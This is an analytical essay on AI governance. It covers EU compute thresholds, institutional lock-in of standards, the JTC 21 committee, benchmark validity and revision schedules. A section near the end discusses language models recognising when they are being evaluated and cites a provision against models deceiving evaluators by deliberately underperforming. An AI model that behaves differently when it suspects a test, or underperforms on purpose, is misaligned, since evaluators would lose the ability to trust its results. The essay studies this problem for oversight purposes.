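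Compute also determines when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify the model without meeting the test, although a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the systemic-risk threshold.

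### A sudden change in OpenAI's models

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

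Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between for the next token. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

Several explanations are possible. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power at once. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. He doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

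Loss can also fall faster without models' capabilities improving equally fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indices show no matching break. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use additional output.

The METR chart plots loss against release date, not compute, so it does not show whether OpenAI's newer models improved because the company used more operations or because each operation achieved more. In the first case, the old relation between compute and capability may still hold, and the models are further above both thresholds. In the second, other developers may eventually reach the same capability while staying below them. The chart does show that a trend fitted to several years of data can break within months, which is a good reason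 not to assume that a threshold set now will suit the models of 2029.

Even a regulator who knew the cause would have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As those models improve, a model trained with 10^25 operations falls further behind them, which is an argument for raising the threshold. But a model that can help a novice make a weapon does not become safer because a better one exists. If training such a model takes fewer operations each year, a threshold meant to catch it has to come down.

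Pachocki proposes using loss as a shared metric for safety standards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the wait to find better training methods. Loss is also harder than compute to compare between companies because, as Mowshowitz explains, scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens. The European count of operations covers reinforcement learning more completely than loss does.

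### Powers to change the thresholds

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so by delegated act, which doesn't require a full new law. According to a European Commission Q&A page, it could change the number or add further thresholds. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25, although lawmakers had just amended other parts of the Act. Toh and Jain still gave the same number in September.

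The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can consider the model's number of users, its autonomy and the tools it has access to. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks for reasons such as their reach. Each designation is a separate decision, so the unchanged text of Article 51 does not show whether the Commission has used this power.

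Providers can challenge the Commission's classification too. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment.

Designation could make up for many of the threshold's weaknesses, but it takes much more work than counting operations. Someone has to notice the model, gather evidence about it and defend the decision. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained powers to demand access to models on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small will probably have to rely on the threshold for most models and save designation for a few.

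In the United States, the Commerce Department's duty to update the federal threshold ended with the order. The order's successor, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, calls instead for a classified benchmarking process to decide from a model's cyber capabilities whether it belongs in the voluntary review, according to the Congressional Research Service. Testing capabilities comes closer to measuring what the government wants to know, but outsiders cannot check a classified result. A developer in California can work out from its training plan whether a model will cross the state's compute threshold, but it must wait for the classified assessment to learn whether the federal framework covers the same model.

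## Does agreement between standards lock in untested assumptions?

A criterion is locked in when it persists because many bodies depend on it, whether or not it is still well founded. Criteria can also last for decades because they work, because nobody has found better ones, or because nobody has checked them. A claim of lock-in can be tested if it requires both that researchers have published good evidence that the criterion does not show what its users think it shows, and that the users keep it mainly because others rely on it. The claim fails if a committee revises the criterion within a few years of that evidence, or keeps it only for lack of an alternative.

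The four-fifths rule meets the first condition, since US agencies warned in 1979 that it was not a legal definition and some software still presented it as one in 2022. It is less clear that the rule meets the second condition, because some developers had probably never read the warning, and a developer who copies a number out of ignorance could easily drop it.

### Why organisations copy criteria and keep them

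In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow alike, and described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that an organisation depends on. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train in similar places and carry ideas from job to job. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because an organisation with unclear goals or a poorly understood technology tends to copy others it considers successful. DiMaggio and Powell stressed that these pressures can make organisations more alike without making them more efficient.

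Their theory predicts the most copying where the link between a test and its goal is least certain, as it is in much of AI evaluation. Agreement also provides the least evidence in these cases, because if nine committees adopt a definition because a tenth did, only one has examined it.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because others expect them to, and gain legitimacy by doing so. When these structures fit the daily work badly, managers keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and avoid inspecting results too closely. In their example, hospitals count patients treated rather than patients cured. An AI company could likewise count its completed impact assessments without checking whether any of them changed a product.

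Economists have studied why some choices are hard to reverse. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David traced the standard keyboard layout to early typewriters whose moving parts jammed. Later machines did not have this problem, but David argued that the layout persisted because typists learned the one employers owned, employers bought machines typists could use, costs fell as more people used the layout, and retraining was expensive.

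Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the QWERTY example in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard weak, partly because August Dvorak had probably been involved in the US Navy test that favoured it. If they are right, QWERTY does not meet the first condition for lock-in, because it persisted without good evidence against it.

Brian Arthur supplied the mathematics in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In Arthur's model, adopters arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people use it. Applied to two criteria, a newcomer picks the new one only if

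v_new + r × n_new > v_old + r × n_old

Here v is the value the newcomer places on the criterion itself, n is the number of bodies already using it, and r is the benefit the newcomer gets from each of those bodies. The newcomer therefore chooses the old criterion whenever its lead in users is larger than (v_new − v_old) / r.

Suppose a standards body thinks a new criterion is worth €300,000 more to its members than the old one, and each other body that uses the same criterion saves them €50,000 in repeated testing. The body will choose the new criterion if the old one leads by fewer than six bodies. If the old one leads by seven, the body will choose the old one even though it thinks the new one is better, which raises the lead to eight. Arthur showed that when adopters with different preferences arrive in random order, one technology eventually takes the whole market. Which one does so depends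 on chance events early on, and it may be the worse of the two.

The adopters in Arthur's model cannot agree to switch together, but committees exist to make such agreements. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled both situations in *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988) and found that committees reach a common choice more often than markets do, but more slowly. A good crosswalk also weakens lock-in. If it lets a company reuse half of its evidence under a different criterion, the benefit of staying with the majority falls to €25,000 per user, and the new criterion can overcome a lead of up to eleven users.

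European law gives a further advantage to whichever standard the Official Journal cites because, as Gornet and Maxwell concluded, companies have little practical alternative to a harmonised standard. In the formula, this raises the cited standard's value even for the first company to use it. But member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal removes the advantage for every company at once, whereas no typist or typewriter maker could have removed the keyboard's advantage for everyone.

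### What 436 ethics charters have in common

Ethics charters are a good place to look for imitation, because hundreds of organisations wrote them within a few years. For *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), Gornet and three colleagues collected 730 documents listed in earlier reviews or databases. They kept the 436 that were accessible, final, in English, prescriptive and about AI ethics. Three of the four annotators rechecked a tenth of the documents without seeing the first verdicts, and their agreement was fairly high (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

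Software then divided the texts into short segments and grouped words that occurred together into six clusters: two technical, two regulatory, one about business and one generic. The researchers repeated the analysis on documents that mentioned particular principles. The clusters did not change for transparency (257 documents) or trust (279), which suggests that engineers, regulators and businesses all use these words. Forms of "fair" appeared in 72% of the documents and forms of "explain" in 67%. Documents on "explainable AI", a narrower technical term, still had a distinct vocabulary.

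A word may have come into general use because people can each take it to mean something different. Gornet raises this possibility for "fairness", and notes that some charters present unfairness as a fault of AI while others present AI as the cure for human unfairness. This kind of agreement locks in very little, because a company can keep the word and change its measure without any other organisation having to adjust.

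The thesis contains better evidence for Meyer and Rowan's theory. Gornet concludes that publishing a charter signaled that a company, university or government belonged in the discussion, and that the charter's existence mattered as much as its content. An earlier study Gornet cites found that only 15% of such guidelines explained how their authors had arrived at the recommendations. In another, developers told to consider ethical guidelines did not noticeably change how they worked.

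The analysis cannot show who copied whom, because it compares documents without following them over time, and organisations that think about the same technology may use the same words independently. The researchers also included only documents that others had already listed, which favours the mainstream. Their method tends to miss rare themes. Gornet acknowledges that this partly explains why subjects such as structural racism hardly appear in the results.

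### How committee members write

Gornet also interviewed members of JTC 21, the European AI standards committee, and some described imitation directly. One said newcomers learn to write standards by imitating the texts of more experienced colleagues. The same expert's first work at ISO came back with hundreds of comments on grammar, typos and style.

Another contributor at first quoted sources for each proposal, but a colleague advised against it because opponents would look up the sources, find something unclear and use it to discredit the proposal. This helps explain why justifications disappear when criteria move between bodies. Omitting them also makes lock-in harder to detect, since nobody can check later evidence against a reason the committee never wrote down. Source notes like those in the draft of EN 18286 show where wording came from, but they don't usually explain why anyone believed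 it.

Few people write the standards. One interviewee estimated that about fifteen experts were active across all of JTC 21's working groups, out of hundreds registered. Many of the others read emails and report to their employers. A "hard core" of two or three people tried to attend everything, and one expert described up to 11 hours of meetings a week between JTC 21 and its international counterpart, SC 42. When the same people write for both committees, an assumption can pass from one to the other without anyone arguing for it, which DiMaggio and Powell would call normative pressure.

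Taking part requires time and money, which affects who stays. Large companies can assign teams, and following standards is often part of an employee's job. Academics often have to find money for travel and get little credit for anonymous work. Gornet concludes that large multinational companies are over-represented and hold significant influence. Long-standing industry experts instead regarded the procedures as mature and blamed newcomers for not following them. Another interviewee complained that newcomers also reopen questions a group thought it had settled. This slows a committee down, but it is one of the few ways an old assumption gets re-examined.

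Gornet argues that committees avoid difficult value judgments by keeping standards general, so the texts recycle the content of ethics charters. One expert recalled that two paragraphs of the proposal for a trustworthiness standard took two years. Gornet warns that the resulting standard could largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements, and recommends standards for particular sectors instead, where a committee could be specific. A requirement as general as "The system shall be fair" is also almost impossible to prove wrong, so evidence will rarely force a committee to revise it.

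These interviews took place before JTC 21 finished its first standard for the AI Act, and they record what experts chose to tell a researcher. They are good evidence about working habits. Showing that those habits kept a faulty criterion in place would require comparing successive drafts with the objections members raised, and outsiders have access to neither.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about how the Commission oversees AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish JTC 21's minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name their clients.

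The European Commission replied that it had no list of affiliations. CEN-CENELEC's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its rules restrict working documents to the organisations cooperating on them. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because they would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge.

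On industry's share of the seats, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This does not necessarily contradict Gornet, because the Commission's reply gives no response rate, an independent consultant may work for technology companies, and these groups could be a majority of registered experts but a minority of those who write the standards. The full results are on the internal platform, so most readers cannot check them.

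In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for a meeting in her letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She pointed out that the Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies access to finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether the same is true of minutes and lists of participants.

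Anjinho closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. She nevertheless encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and suggested how it could do so. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's news item *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) led with that request rather than the finding in the Commission's favour.

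The Commission's review is an obstacle to lock-in. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined every draft for the AI Act, using a checklist that covers, among other things, whether requirements are clear and whether tests are reproducible and appropriate for demonstrating compliance. The main problems they found concerned the level of detail, the overlap between standards, and their structure and scope. A reviewer could use the word "appropriate" to ask whether a test measures the right property, but reproducibility is much easier to check, and a reproducible test can still be consistently wrong.

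In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The proposal aims to make standard-setting faster and represent smaller companies better (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*). Faster work would help providers who are waiting for standards, and could also shorten revisions. But it would leave outsiders less time to object, so lawmakers have a good reason to add a duty to publish minutes and reasons.

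### Benchmarks that assume their own validity

Standards bodies and AI institutes often take their tests from researchers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, examined how well researchers justify these tests. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, looking at what each was said to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored answers.

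About half of the benchmarks aimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Leaving out these methods can easily mislead readers. If two models answer 70% and 73% of 500 questions correctly, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about that size. A committee that set a threshold of 72% would then pass one model and fail the other by luck.

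Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the property they want to measure, sample tasks that represent it, prepare for questions leaking into training data, and explain why the score supports their claims. They also advise caution in reusing older data sets, because the new benchmark keeps the old one's flaws.

The review shows that published benchmarks often rest on untested assumptions, so a standards body that adopts one will often adopt some of those assumptions too. It does not show that the assumptions become locked in, because the experts judged published papers and did not follow how the benchmarks were later used. A benchmark may also turn out to be valid even if its developers gave no evidence that it was.

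### When a model recognises the test

Most frameworks assume that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use. For a pump or a program that ranks job applicants, this assumption is easy to justify if the test conditions are realistic. It can fail if the product can detect the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. Since 2017 the EU has also required emissions tests on the road.

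Language models can often recognise tests too. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. The best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases.

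The model may have suspected a test and then done what it would have done anyway, so this figure does not show that suspicion improved its behaviour. But it does make a clean result weaker evidence. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task in 1,000 when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. In 10,000 test tasks without any suspicion, the chance of seeing no harm would be about 0.005%. If the model is suspicious in 96% of them, only 400 tasks could reveal the behaviour, and the chance of a clean result rises to 67%. To have a 95% chance of catching the behaviour at least once, a tester would need about 75,000 tasks, instead of the 3,000 needed without suspicion.

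Existing texts deal with this problem unevenly.

| Text | Relevant provision | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework, 2023 | Measure performance in conditions similar to actual use | Helps if the model cannot spot the remaining differences |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Permits tests in real-world conditions; requires monitoring after sale | Can reveal a difference, but often only after release |
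| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by underperforming on purpose | Addresses the problem directly |
| International network's guidance, 2026 | Discuss a benchmark's limits as a measure | Depends on the evaluator treating recognition as a limit |

The Code of Practice came out within months of the study by Needham and colleagues, so its drafters were not locked into the old assumption. But its provision on deceiving evaluators applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models, and only to companies that sign the Code. It is too early to tell whether the ISO/IEC standards will lock the assumption in. If SC 42 renews its documents on testing without considering models that recognise tests, the first condition for lock-in will hold. Whether the second holds would depend on why its members renewed them.

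Realistic tests are a partial remedy at best, since a better model may detect smaller clues. Testers can also report how often a model mentioned being tested and give separate results for the cases where it did not. This would have taken little extra work in the 2025 joint exercises, because the institutes already kept logs. But a model can suspect a test without saying so, which would make the separate results look more reassuring than they should.

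### What agreement makes easier

Shared criteria also help people find mistakes. Two other institutes ran the same benchmark as the Singaporean institute and got higher scores, which led the Singaporean institute to discover that its program had marked correct maths answers wrong. If each had used its own test, they would have had no reason to suspect a fault. However, all three could still have shared a wrong belief about what the questions measured.

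Convergence saves money for critics as well as for companies. The EU gives ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, about €1.37 million a year for work on all subjects, and gives the trade union confederation ETUC about €366,000. According to the European Commission, ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and a small-business association leads the group on risk and quality management. These organisations could not afford to follow thirty national committees, but with a single committee they at least know where to send their objections.

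Wide review is another argument for agreement. EN 18286, for example, involved nearly 400 experts and more than 4,000 comments. Suppose each expert who reads a draft closely has a 1% chance of noticing that a particular test does not measure what it should. If they read independently, the chance that at least one notices is 98% with 400 readers and 14% with fifteen, the interviewee's estimate of JTC 21's active members.

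Both figures may be accurate, because national bodies can comment on a draft without attending working groups. But the 4,000 comments include minor edits, such as the expert's hundreds of style corrections. Standards bodies' comment forms already label each comment as general, technical or editorial, so CEN-CENELEC could publish the total for each type without naming anyone or releasing the draft. Readers could then judge how closely people had examined the substance.

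The European Commission's refusal to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act is the clearest evidence against strong lock-in. It shows that a regulator that compares a standard's purpose with its own can reject the standard, even if it is finished and companies already use it. However, the Commission rejected this one before giving it legal force. Nobody has yet tested whether it would withdraw an AI standard that thousands of providers had already built their compliance on.

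### Revision speeds

Scheduled revision is supposed to prevent lock-in, but the schedules differ enormously.

| Text or test | First published | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | August 2024 | OpenAI gave it up in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | September 2023 | Five new versions between February and July 2026 |
| AI Act's compute threshold | July 2024 | Commission must amend it when necessary; unchanged so far |
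| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Review due within five years |

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create, after 18 months. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The company published this evidence, and its role in creating the benchmark did not lock it into using it.

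ISO reviews each international standard at least every five years, and its members vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. The review of ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore due by December 2028. If members vote for a revision and it takes three years, a fault noticed in early 2024 could remain until late 2031. ISO can start earlier or publish a short amendment, so this is closer to the worst case than to the normal one. Still, three benchmarks with the lifespan of SWE-bench Verified could be released and retired in succession within one review period.

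Changing tests quickly also has drawbacks. A company that replaces its tests every few months cannot easily show whether its models have become safer, and outsiders may suspect, as they did with Anthropic, that it changed a threshold because a model had reached it. A standard that changes slowly lets buyers compare this year's product with last year's. When what a standard covers changes little, as with the duty to keep logs, reviewing it every five years is reasonable.

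The difficulty comes from putting lasting requirements and named benchmarks in one document. Committees know that a named benchmark will age quickly, so they tend to leave it out and write something general, which produces the vague standards that Gornet criticises. They could instead put the lasting requirement in the standard, such as evidence that a test measures the property in question, and list accepted tests in a separate register with dated versions. Someone would need the authority to remove a test from the register.

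Removing a test from the register would be harder than adding one. OpenAI could drop SWE-bench Verified on its own because no law required a score on it. Once a listed test helps providers prove compliance, those with good scores will have reason to defend it. The body that runs the register should therefore publish its grounds for removal before it lists the first test. For example, it could remove a test when the share of leaked questions, or of correct answers marked wrong, exceeds a set limit.
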